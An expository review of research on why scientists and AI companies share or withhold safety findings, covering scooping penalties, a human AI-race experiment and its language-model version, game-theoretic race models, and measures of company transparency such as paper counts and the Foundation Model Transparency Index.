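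Scientists greatly overestimate the penalty for being scooped. Kellogg Insight (2025), a magazine of Northwestern University's business school, reports that they expected a scooped project to get 59% fewer citations, nearly three times the real loss. This matters because scientists decide whether to share based on what they expect to lose.

The cell-line game by Haeussler, Jiang and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much scientists' beliefs about the penalty for losing could matter. When the winner received 100 and the loser nothing, Anna helped her rival only if she saw more than a 29% chance of needing him later. With the other numbers unchanged, that threshold would fall to 23% if she thought the penalty for losing was 59, and to 16% if she knew it was 21. Telling scientists the real size of the penalty might therefore make some of them more open, though none of these studies tested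 this.

The real penalty may be larger than 21% for some teams. A race appears in the records only if both teams got far enough to deposit a structure, so the records miss teams that heard about a rival early and gave up. A single paper may also matter much more to some researchers' careers than the average shows, as it often does for doctoral students. But if experienced teams both win more races and attract more citations anyway, a simple comparison of winners and losers would exaggerate the penalty for losing.

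Teams that come second may also fare unusually well in structural biology. A second structure of the same protein can confirm or correct the first. Reporting a flaw in an AI model a second time might add less, especially if the developer has already fixed it.

### Haste in competitive fields

Fear of losing a race can also lower the quality of what scientists release. Hill and Stein, in *Race to the Bottom*, model scientists who choose whether to start a project and how long to work on it before publishing. More time improves the work but gives a rival more time to publish first. The most promising projects attract the most competitors, so the model predicts that scientists will rush these projects most and do them worst.

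The Protein Data Bank also holds standard measures of how well a structure fits the experimental data, so Hill and Stein could compare the quality of thousands of projects without relying on anyone's opinion. Scientists in the most competitive races deposited their structures two months faster than those working on lower-priority proteins, as Kellogg Insight reports, and their work was significantly worse.

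Important proteins could be harder to work on, which would lower quality even without a race. To test this, Hill and Stein looked at scientists whose jobs depend less on publishing first. Stein (2021) reports in her doctoral thesis that the links between a protein's promise and the speed and quality of the work were weaker among these scientists. If difficulty alone explained the lower quality, their work on important proteins should have been equally poor. This comparison is the study's closest to an experiment on rewards, since the two groups did similar work under different incentives. However, the scientists were not randomly assigned to their jobs, and people who choose a job with less pressure to publish may also be more careful.

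Earlier surveys linked competition to somewhat greater secrecy about unpublished results. But these records suggest that once a project is nearly finished, competition makes scientists release results sooner and in a rougher state. The same scientist could do both, keeping quiet for a year and then hurrying to publish.

In safety research, the value of releasing work quickly depends on what is being released. A rough early warning about a dangerous flaw may be worth more than a polished account two months later, but a rushed evaluation tool could be worse than none, because developers may wrongly conclude from its scores that an unsafe model is safe.

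### An AI race with Safe and Unsafe moves

Competition might also make AI developers less cautious, as many theoretical models of AI races predict. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested this with pairs of people, each playing a company racing to develop a technology. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved their company forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps.

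The race lasted at least five rounds and had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, giving it an expected length of nine rounds. When it ended, the player with more steps won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Players also earned points each round. If both chose Safe, each got 1 point, and if both chose Unsafe, each got 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 points and the Safe player got 0.6.

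The drawback of Unsafe moves came at the end, when a player who won or tied risked a setback that would wipe out all their earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was the share of their moves that had been Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in a third of the rounds had a 20% chance of losing these earnings. A player who lost the race did not face this risk.

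The rules imply the following average earnings, in points, for a race of nine rounds.

| A player's choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe, against a rival who does the same | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always Unsafe, against a rival who does the same | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Always Unsafe, against a rival who is always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Unsafe once, against a rival who is always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |

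Always playing Unsafe is ruinous when the maximum risk is 90%. But playing Unsafe just once puts a player half a step ahead of a rival who always plays Safe, which is enough to win the whole prize at a risk of only 10%. Players can therefore gain by being slightly less careful than their rivals, even at the highest level of risk. This may help explain why the level of risk mattered less than the researchers expected.

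Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting data. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected attitudes to risk, which they measured beforehand by having each participant choose one of six gambles, to predict Unsafe play. The data supported neither prediction. Players made Unsafe moves 56% of the time at both levels of risk, and their choice of gamble had no significant link with their moves in the race.

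The researchers added the group with a maximum risk of 10% later, after seeing that players were not behaving as their original model predicted. This group chose Unsafe 64% of the time, significantly more often than the other two groups in a direct comparison. (One figure caption in the paper reverses this result.) But the difference was not significant in the main regressions, which cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants from the second round onwards.

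The groups differed in more than the level of risk. The researchers recruited them one after another over more than a year through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group, 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. The main regressions control for nationality, sex and age, but people who signed up at different times may have differed in other ways.

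### Reactions to a rival

After the registered predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. In a regression that also accounts for the player's own last move and their position in the race, an Unsafe move by the rival more than doubled the odds of an Unsafe move in reply. For a player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time, that raises the chance to about 70%.

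This resembles conditional cooperation, but the evidence is weaker than it looks from those figures. The researchers had originally planned to use a type of model that lets each pair have its own general tendency towards Unsafe play. In that type of model, the estimated effect was less than half as large as in their main analysis and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent imitation may therefore come from pairs in which both players were inclined to play Unsafe from the start.

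The paper's title refers to a second pattern, that players who fell behind chose Unsafe more often, but the evidence for it is weaker still. In the most detailed regressions, the pattern appears among players in pairs where both had just chosen Safe, and it is barely significant (p = 0.048) even when the regression includes each player's first move, and not significant otherwise. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimates suggest that those further ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again. The experiment therefore does not establish that falling behind tempts people to take risks, though it may well do so.

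Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that transparency and monitoring might stop unsafe conduct from spreading between competitors. Their experiment did not test this, because every player could always see the rival's last move. If people do copy what they see, openness could lead developers to copy a rival's shortcuts as easily as its strict safety tests.

The study doesn't show that its participants were AI researchers. Their average age was about 28, they came from dozens of countries, and they had a few pounds at stake. They also chose how cautious to be, not whether to share, and no player could give a rival a safety method. An Unsafe move put only the player's own earnings at risk, so there was no shared hazard to give players a reason to help each other.

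### Language models in the same race

A month later, a team that included both researchers published *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), a version of the race with language models as players. The team kept the rules of the two-player game and added races with three to five players. They tested seven models, first checking whether each could recall the rules, keep track of the race and calculate payoffs.

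Some models could repeat the rules correctly and still lose track of the state of the race or miscalculate what a choice was worth. Supplying the correct arithmetic could change a model's later moves. So could changing only the labels for the two options, though a person who understood the game would have no reason to react to a new label.

The models did not share a common strategy. Two models that played Unsafe about equally often overall could respond quite differently to a rival's last move or to falling behind, and adding more players had no consistent effect. Pham and colleagues describe their findings as exploratory and limited to the models, prompts and settings they used. The experiment therefore neither confirms nor refutes the patterns found among human players, and language models are a poor substitute for human participants in studying how developers behave in a race.

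## Formal models of rivals who may share

Unlike the players in the race experiment, a company with a useful safety finding has something to give its rivals. A simple calculation shows why it might keep the finding to itself.

### One company's decision

The numbers here are invented for illustration. A serious accident at any of five frontier developers would cost each of them 500 in lost customers and harsher rules. One developer has a safety finding that would cut the chance of an accident by 1 percentage point if its rivals could use it. Releasing the finding would cost that developer 1 in effort to prepare it and 6 in lost advantage, because the finding would help rivals improve their products.

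By sharing the finding, the company would gain 1% of 500, which is 5, but lose 7, so it withholds the finding. All five companies together would have gained 25.

The lost advantage is also partly a transfer, since business that the company loses goes to its rivals. If the rivals pick up the whole 6, release costs the industry only the 1 spent on effort, and the five companies together would be 24 better off. The company still doesn't release, because it would itself end up 2 worse off. If competition lowers prices, some of the 6 goes to customers instead, and the companies' total gain is smaller by that amount.

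Fairly small changes to the numbers can reverse the decision.

| Change to the example | Company gains | Company pays | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 7 | Withhold |
| An accident costs each company 800 | 8 | 7 | Release |
| The finding cuts the risk by 1.5 points | 7.5 | 7 | Release |
| The finding is of little use in products, so the lost advantage is 3 | 5 | 4 | Release |
| Release also earns a better reputation worth 3 | 8 | 7 | Release |
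| There are ten companies instead of five | 5 | 7 | Withhold |

With ten companies, the total gain doubles to 50, but the company still counts only its own 5. It also ignores harm to people outside the industry, who may have much more to lose from an accident than the companies do.

Now suppose that each of the five companies has a finding like this one. If all of them release, each gains 25 from the lower risk and spends 1 in effort. If the lost advantages are pure transfers, they cancel out, and each company ends up 24 ahead. But a company that withholds its finding while the other four release ends up 26 ahead, because it gains 20 from the lower risk and 6 in advantage from the others. Withholding is therefore the dominant strategy, as in the public goods game.

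### When the worst or the best contribution decides

In the example, every release lowers the risk by the same amount. Under a weakest-link structure, the danger comes from the least careful company, and the finding helps only if that company uses it. The company with the finding can then get the whole benefit by sending it privately to that one rival. If the advantage lost by sharing with all four rivals is split equally among them, the company loses 1.5 in advantage by sharing with one and spends 1 in effort. It shares because its gain of 5 is larger than its total loss of 2.5.

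However, the least careful company may also be the least likely to act on a warning. If there is only a 40% chance that it will, the expected gain falls to 2, and even private sharing is no longer worthwhile.

Under a best-shot structure, one good contribution is enough. Suppose an accident would cost each company 800, and each company has a different method for fixing the same flaw. Any one method would bring the full 1-point reduction in accident risk, which is worth 8 to each company. A company that expects nobody else to act should release its method, because releasing it costs only 7. If it expects someone else to act, it should wait and gain the 8 without spending the 7.

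When the companies can't settle who goes first, it may be that none of them releases. Releasing is worthwhile for a company only if the chance that nobody else releases is at least seven in eight. If all five companies follow the same strategy, the only stable one is for each to release with a probability of about 3%, which leaves an 85% chance that none does. A company with clearly more at stake than the others could solve the problem, since everyone would expect it to release.

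Real companies would find most of these numbers hard to estimate, especially how much a single finding changes the chance of an accident. A company that would rather not publish could easily let wishful thinking shape its estimates.

### Sharing before a discovery

Scientists racing for credit must also decide whether to share data and ideas that could help a rival finish first. Strevens (2017) uses mathematical models in *Scientific Sharing, Communism, and the Social Contract* to examine whether competing research teams would all agree to share what they know before one of them makes the discovery.

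Whether a team gains from sharing depends on the chance that it would eventually make the discovery if it had no rivals, and the chance that it would finish first, given that both teams would eventually succeed. Sharing raises the chance of eventual success. In several of Strevens's models, it doesn't change the chance of finishing first, for instance when it speeds up both teams by the same factor.

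In another invented example, team A has a 50% chance of eventually succeeding and team B has a 40% chance. If both would succeed, A finishes first 60% of the time.

| | No sharing | Sharing helps both equally | Sharing mostly helps B catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A would eventually succeed | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| B would eventually succeed | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| A finishes first if both would succeed | 60% | 60% | 30% |
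| A gets the credit | 42% | 53% | 41% |
| B gets the credit | 28% | 35% | 47% |

When sharing helps both teams equally, each has a better chance of getting the credit because someone is more likely to make the discovery, so both should be willing to sign an agreement to share. When sharing mostly helps B catch up, A loses slightly, even though the discovery becomes much more likely. In this example, A gains from the exchange only if its chance of finishing first stays above one in three.

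Strevens's argument supports an agreement to share results, but it does not show that teams would share without one, because a team would do even better if it received everyone else's results and shared none of its own.

The same reasoning suggests why AI companies might treat safety and capability results differently. A more efficient training method helps a rival build a better model sooner, so it changes who is likely to win. A method for detecting when a model deceives its users may make a rival's model safer without speeding up its launch. Companies could then gain from agreeing to share safety findings while keeping capability findings secret.

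But that depends on a clean separation between safety and capability, which Blomquist and colleagues doubt exists for much technical work. Safety can also be a selling point, in which case a company that gives away its safety methods loses customers even if no launch date changes. And companies that think they are ahead, as many may, will expect to lose more from an exchange than they gain.

### Credit for partial results

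Heesen (2017), in *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science*, argues that scientists often need no agreement at all, because they can earn credit for each step towards a discovery. ("Communism" was Merton's name for the norm that findings belong to the whole scientific community.)

In Heesen's model, scientists compete to finish a project with several stages. Whoever finishes a stage can publish it at once or keep it secret. Publishing earns the credit for that stage but lets everyone else start on the next one. Secrecy gives the scientist a head start, but a rival may finish the same stage and publish it.

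Two equally fast scientists compete on a project with two equally hard stages, each worth 16 units of credit. A scientist who completes the first stage and publishes it gets 16 and has an even chance of winning the other 16, so she expects 24. If she keeps it secret, she has an even chance of completing the second stage before her rival completes the first, which would earn her all 32. Otherwise her rival publishes the first stage, and she is left with an even chance of winning 16. Her expected credit from secrecy is therefore 20, less than the 24 from publishing, so she publishes.

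Heesen also gives an example in which the second stage takes a third as long as the first but earns the same credit, which makes a head start much more valuable. The same calculation gives the scientist a 75% chance of finishing the project before her rival catches up, and an expected credit of 26 from secrecy. Both scientists therefore keep their results secret. They also do so if the two stages are equally hard but the second earns more than twice as much credit as the first.

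Heesen proves a general version of this. If credit per unit of expected working time never rises from one stage to the next, publishing each stage as soon as it is finished is the only stable outcome, for any number of scientists and stages. This holds even when one scientist would prefer that nobody shared. In another of his examples, one scientist works three times as fast as the other and would expect 27 units of credit if neither shared and 24 if both did. But the slower scientist gains by publishing whether or not the faster one does, and once the slower one publishes, the faster one does better by publishing too.

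Real credit does not always follow this pattern. Heesen accepts that science often rewards the social value of a result more than its difficulty, and that whoever completes the final step may get a large share of the credit. Schawlow and Townes published the theory behind the laser before anyone had built one, and they seem to have lost the race to build the first one partly because their paper encouraged other teams.

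Strevens and Heesen reach different conclusions mainly because Heesen lets scientists collect credit along the way. Heesen also assumes that somebody always completes the project, so one scientist's gain is another's loss. Strevens allows for projects that nobody finishes, which Heesen concedes is more realistic, so sharing can benefit everyone in Strevens's model. Both assume that whoever is first gets all the credit. The scooped teams that Hill and Stein studied kept a good part of their credit, so a leader may risk less by sharing than either model implies.

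In AI safety, Heesen's condition probably holds for some researchers, because they earn credit with each paper, but it probably fails for their employers. A company earns little from the intermediate steps and much more from launching a better product, so it has the same incentive as the scientists who don't share. Heesen's argument also covers only results large enough to publish. He suggests giving scientists credit for sharing smaller pieces of work.

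### Three companies in a race

Both models of science concern credit and do not include harm to anyone. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) combines a race for a prize with a danger that all the racers share.

Gan's model begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers. More capability research brings the end point closer, which leaves less time to learn how to make powerful systems safe. This raises the chance of a catastrophe that would destroy every company's business.

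Two things make a company go faster than the industry as a whole would choose. The first is competition for commercial leadership. In the main version of the model, a company that finishes a year ahead of two rivals who tie has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with one in three if all three finish together. The second is the shared risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out all three companies. Each company counts only its own loss, just as the company in the five-company example counted only 5 of the 25.

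A company will accept another month of delay only if the month makes a catastrophe sufficiently less likely. Gan measures this by the cut in cumulative hazard, which is the monthly rate of danger added up over the whole period. For a racing company, the cut must be at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π,

where N is the number of companies, r is the monthly rate at which they discount future profits, κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and π = 0.5, a racing company needs a cut of about 8.3% for each month of delay. An industry that chose one speed for everybody would need only r, or 0.25%, because somebody wins the prize at any speed and the industry counts all the losses.

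| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing companies | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The same companies, but speed does not affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule on research | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| The best common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Gan presents these figures as a scenario, not a forecast. The 18 months, the 75% probability and the three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation. Gan also assumed that racing companies would spend half their computing power on capability research, and set κ to produce that result. The model therefore takes the speed of the race as an input and estimates how much slower the companies would go under a common rule.

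That estimate is sensitive to what the model leaves out. A research share of 0.06% for nearly six years is close to a halt. The companies in the model accept it partly because they earn nothing from customers along the way and the model includes no benefit to the public from getting better AI sooner.

The results also depend on how dangerous the race is. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule reduces it to 3.8%, so there is much less to gain from slowing down. If the full-speed probability is below about 12%, companies in the model never choose to spend half their computing power on research, however strong the contest, because the shared hazard and impatience alone would lead them to spend more. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median probabilities of 5% to 10%, though these are not estimates for a race at full speed.

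Gan attributes most of the racing to the contest, but the contest's share depends partly on whether it is removed before or after companies count all the danger that their own research adds. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and a common rule, while removing it second closes only 39%. The order matters because the contest and the uncounted harm multiply each other's effects. A company that counts a third of the harm gives three times as much relative weight to every private gain from speed, including a better chance of the prize. With the lower danger level, the figures are 69% and 20%.

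### What publication does to the race

In Gan's model, companies slow to the pace of the common rule if they all publish their capability findings fully and immediately, even though each can then build on everyone else's work.

All the companies then work from the same frontier, so none of them can improve its odds of winning the prize by doing more research. Each company's research also makes every company's systems more dangerous, not just its own. With three companies, each one's research moves the shared frontier a third as far as the same effort by all three would, and adds a third as much danger. Gains from speed and losses from danger shrink in the same proportion, so each company weighs them as the whole industry would.

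The model leaves out the cost of capability research. Including it would give companies another reason to slow down, because each could leave the work to the others. This free-riding might even be useful, because less capability research would give everyone more time to learn about safety.

Real releases fall short of this ideal. A company that publishes six months late has a six-month head start, which restores part of the contest. It can also keep some of its research private and speed up work on that part. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out. Nor does the model cover people who might deliberately misuse published methods, because Gan treats the catastrophe as a loss of control over AI.

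Companies would also have to be willing to publish. Heesen's model suggests that they would hold results back when the largest reward comes at the end, and Gan does not claim that companies would publish openly without enforcement. The result is best read as an explanation of why secrecy speeds up a race, and it gives little support for releasing a powerful model today.

Gan notes that publishing safety findings has a different effect, but does not model it. In the closest calculation, safety research becomes more productive for every company, which is roughly what sharing safety findings might do. A 25% increase in productivity lowers the catastrophe probability from 75% to 63% if the companies keep their original speed. But they respond by raising their research share from 50% to 61%, which brings the probability back up to 66%. Across the cases Gan tested in which safety research becomes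 more productive, this response by racing companies cancels between 26% and 34% of the safety gain. In the model, sharing safety findings would still make the race safer, but would not slow it down.

The set-up also implies that a company would share a pure safety finding if the effort is small enough, although Gan doesn't draw this out. Such a finding doesn't by itself change when anyone finishes, so releasing it would not directly reduce the company's chance of the prize. In the terms of the five-company example, the lost advantage is close to zero. Releasing the finding would also make a catastrophe less likely, which benefits the company as well as its rivals.

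### More companies

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models how the value of finishing first can weaken safety incentives. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines how this conflict between speed and safety depends on the number of firms. In its model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm must divide its limited resources between speed and safety.

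As the number of firms grows, the industry puts a larger share of its resources into speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. Beyond a certain number, firms keep racing even though each expects AGI to leave it worse off. Dziuda explains in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a University of Chicago article about the paper, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

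An example with invented numbers shows why firms might keep racing even when they expect to lose by it. Suppose three firms are racing, with a 40% chance of a catastrophe that would cost each firm 400. If there is no catastrophe, the winner earns 300. A firm that races expects to lose 160 from the catastrophe and gain 60 from its one-in-three chance of winning, for a total of −100. A firm that drops out expects −160 if the danger stays the same. Every firm would be better off with no race at all, but none gains by dropping out alone.

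Gan agrees with Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that more companies make the industry as a whole more dangerous, at least in the cases he calculates, but he finds that each company doesn't always race harder. The results differ because they divide a fixed pool of resources among more firms, while each new company in Gan's model adds its own computing power to the total. If the number of companies doesn't change the industry's danger at a given research share, companies spend 11% of their computing power on capability research when there are two of them, 50% when there are three, and 95% when there are four. If each new company instead adds its own danger, the share spent on research can fall as companies join, but total risk still rises.

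The two papers also differ on how much one company's restraint helps. According to the University of Chicago's article, a company that can convincingly commit to a slower, safer approach should lead its competitors to slow down too, and all of them may benefit. In Gan's main scenario, when one company cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its rivals slow only from 50% to 35%. This achieves just 27% of the risk reduction that the common rule would.

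In Gan's model, when three companies start level, a small act of restraint by one leads the others to slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times what each company would keep without it. If the prize is worth less than that, they speed up. In the main scenario, it is worth exactly three times as much. In either model, rivals also have to believe the commitment. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, points out that others learn little from a statement of good intentions unless such statements reliably go together with good conduct.

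### Rivals who can respond

In Gan's model, a company decides once how much computing power to devote to research and sticks to that choice. Companies also make a single decision in the models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. Real companies can watch one another and change course, which can make restraint easier to sustain.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms that choose their speed of development at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances steadily at a rate that neither firm controls. Neither firm faces any risk as long as the more advanced one stays at or below the level that current safety knowledge can handle. Above that level, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

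The firms can race at full speed forever, or they can "pace", which means keeping level with safety. Of these two outcomes, only racing can last when the risk is low, and only pacing can last when it is high. In between, either can last, and which one does depends on what each firm expects of the other, as in a stag hunt. A firm that breaks away from pacing gains only a temporary lead, because its rival races to catch up, and both face more danger in the meantime.

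For example, if profits grow by 10% a year when both firms develop at full speed, and safety advances at half that speed, pacing gives up 5 points of growth a year. Both firms are then better off pacing together than racing together if racing brings a constant risk of disaster above about 5% a year. If safety advanced at 80% of full speed, pacing would give up only 2 points, and a risk above about 2% would make it better for both. Even then, each firm may race because it expects the other to.

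This is nearly the opposite of Gan's result, in which racing companies respond to better safety research by speeding up. In Gan's model, more productive safety research leaves less danger for another month of delay to remove, so companies gain less by waiting, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress lets companies grow faster without taking any risk, so they give up less by waiting. Fudenberg and Koh's result depends on a level of capability that everyone knows is perfectly safe, and no developer has such a level today. Gan's assumption that companies never react to one another is hardly more realistic. It is therefore unclear whether sharing safety findings would speed up or slow down a real race.

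Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them. A longer delay lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival can respond. To prevent this, firms would have to reveal how capable their unreleased systems are, but they could keep their methods secret, which is much less disclosure than the full publication in Gan's model.

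### When customers pay for safety

Everyone in these races suffers if anyone has a disaster, but many AI failures are smaller and mostly hurt the business whose product fails. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) studies such failures, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving a customer bad legal advice.

In Tsoy's model, one provider supplies an AI model to several competing firms, which build products with it. Both the provider and the firms can pay for more safety training. Accidents cost the firms money or damage their reputations but do not directly hurt the provider. The provider invests in safety only because the firms will pay higher fees for a safer model.

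The provider may invest too little, because it has to bargain over those fees and captures only part of the benefit. Suppose it captures half, the firms pay by subscription, and quadrupling the provider's safety data only doubles its value for the firms' own tasks. As long as the firms still do some safety training themselves, the provider then collects only about a quarter of the data that would maximise the industry's total profit. The firms would collectively be willing to pay for more, but they negotiate with the provider separately, so it does not collect more. In this case, the firms make up the difference with their own training, so their products are just as safe but the industry spends more than it needs to.

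The firms usually invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its competitors. Taking those sales benefits the firm but not the industry.

Competition therefore encourages safety investment in one part of Tsoy's model but undermines safety in the race models, mainly because the models differ in who bears the harm. A travel agency suffers from its own chatbot's mistakes, and safety training helps it compete. In a race for AGI, a catastrophe harms careful and careless companies alike, and safety work slows a company down. Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks, so the two sets of results can both be right about different kinds of failure.

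Tsoy's main model has a single provider, so it does not cover whether rival providers would share safety work. But the comparison suggests that a provider may have less reason to share safety findings when it has more reason to produce them. A provider has good reason to invest in a kind of safety that customers notice and pay for, such as a chatbot that gives reliable advice, and to keep its methods from rivals. If the danger is a shared catastrophe, the provider has more reason to give its methods away but less reason to pay for developing them.

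## What AI companies publish and withhold

In the formal models, AI companies have reasons both to share safety findings and to keep them private. Outsiders can count the papers companies publish, but they depend on insiders, journalists and occasional accidents to learn what companies withhold.

### Papers from companies and universities

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and classified 1,178 as research on safety and reliability. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). The team found most of them in OpenAlex, an open database of research. It has no Anthropic papers, so the team also collected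 research papers and blog posts from the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI. They left out system cards, in which companies describe a new model's tests and risks.

The team first searched the papers' titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias", "testing" and "privacy", which roughly halved the collection. An OpenAI language model then judged whether each remaining paper was about safety or reliability, and rejected about two-thirds. It also put each paper into one of eight categories. The study is inconsistent about which OpenAI model it used. Its definition of safety was broad enough to include work that makes models more helpful and reliable, which companies would do for commercial reasons anyway.

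Many papers have authors from several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues divided the credit. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got half a paper and half the citations. The totals for all generative AI research, including work unrelated to safety, were as follows.

| | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 969 | 69,453 | 72 |
| Microsoft | 369 | 11,973 | 32 |
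| OpenAI | 64 | 17,709 | 278 |
| Meta | 64 | 12,584 | 196 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 8,127 | 131 |
| Six universities together | 3,578 | 78,858 | 22 |

The companies wrote 30% of the papers and received 60% of the citations. In safety and reliability research, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the universities. Safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. The companies therefore contribute a good deal to public knowledge about safety, and a few of them account for most of its influence.

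A single paper can change the citation totals substantially, though. Strauss and colleagues note that their data seem to omit a paper by Ouyang and colleagues, which was written entirely by OpenAI staff and has about 13,000 citations. Including it would raise OpenAI's total by almost three-quarters.

Company safety research concentrates on alignment (getting a model to behave as people intend) and testing, and most of it concerns models before release. To see how much research covered risks after release, Strauss and colleagues searched all the papers for words linked to eight areas, including medicine, finance, misinformation and copyright. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers matched. After adjusting for authorship, they counted 9 company papers on medical settings, 8 on misinformation and 6 on behaviour such as flattery and persuasion, compared with 53, 53 and 16 from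 universities. They found no papers from either group on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them. Only four of all the papers dealt with moderation and filtering, although companies rely on both to keep their products safe.

The true shares are probably higher, because the search terms were narrow. The medical search looked for hospitals, clinicians and health insurance, so it would have missed a paper on medical diagnosis that used none of those words. The comparison between companies and universities is more reliable, since the same search covered both.

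Strauss and colleagues blame the gap on commercial incentives and a preoccupation with existential risk. But universities also publish little on these topics, and they have no product to protect. A simpler explanation for universities is lack of data, because companies hold the records of how people use their models and rarely share them with outsiders. Free-riding is harder to avoid when the only party able to contribute also has the most to lose from the results.

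### Why papers cannot measure secrecy

Outsiders can count the safety papers a company publishes, but they can't calculate what share of its safety studies it publishes, because they don't know how many it has completed. Suppose one company completes 20 safety studies and publishes 18, while another completes 100 and publishes 40. The second company would look more than twice as generous by a count of papers, even though it withholds 60 studies and the first withholds 2.

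Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind published far fewer papers in 2024 than in 2023, and they mention deliberate restraint as a possible reason. But Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington also published noticeably less, and the universities had no obvious reason to become secretive. Some of the decline everywhere might be due to papers being added to the database late. Google DeepMind may also have published less because researchers moved from open-ended science to products.

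Counting papers but not system cards makes companies look less open than they are, because companies report many of their safety tests in system cards. Paper counts can also overstate openness, because a paper that omits the code or data others need to use its result counts the same as one that includes them.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Another way to measure openness is to list what a company could disclose and check how much it does. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 such items, which cover topics including training data, computing power, risk tests, reports of misuse and protection for whistleblowers. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still treated this third edition as current in October 2026.

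The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to just under 41, close to the 37 in the first edition in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a bad ranking but gain little from a very good one. If so, publishing a ranking will push companies only to a respectable level of openness.

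Part of the fall comes from changes to the index. According to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the team added new items and set a higher standard for several old ones. Four of the 13 companies also appear to be new to the index, since the paper doesn't list a change from 2024 for them, and some of these scored very low. But companies scored in both years lost points too: Mistral fell by 37, Meta by 29, OpenAI by 14, Google by 6, Anthropic by 5 and Amazon by 2. Some companies plainly became less open. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

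Scores also depend on how much effort a company puts into reporting. Every company submitted its own report in 2024, but six, including Anthropic, did not in 2025, so the researchers had to search for the information themselves. Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher, so some apparent secrecy may be reluctance to fill in a long form.

The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses. This fits Tsoy's argument that providers respond to how much customers will pay for safety, since a bank buying a model can demand documents that an ordinary chatbot user would be unlikely to request.

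Most of the 100 items describe a product and how a company made it, and only some concern safety findings that a rival could use. On those items, companies usually reported the results of their risk tests but gave too little detail for others to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its test questions overlapped with its training data. Results published this way contribute much less than the methods behind them would, because nobody else can check or repeat them.

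### What insiders report

Employees can describe what the counts leave out, but their accounts vary in reliability. The best-supported account concerns Google DeepMind. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the company had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. The newspaper relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists (The Next Web, *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies (Nolan, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, 2026), which confirmed that its rules were changing but gave a more favourable reason.

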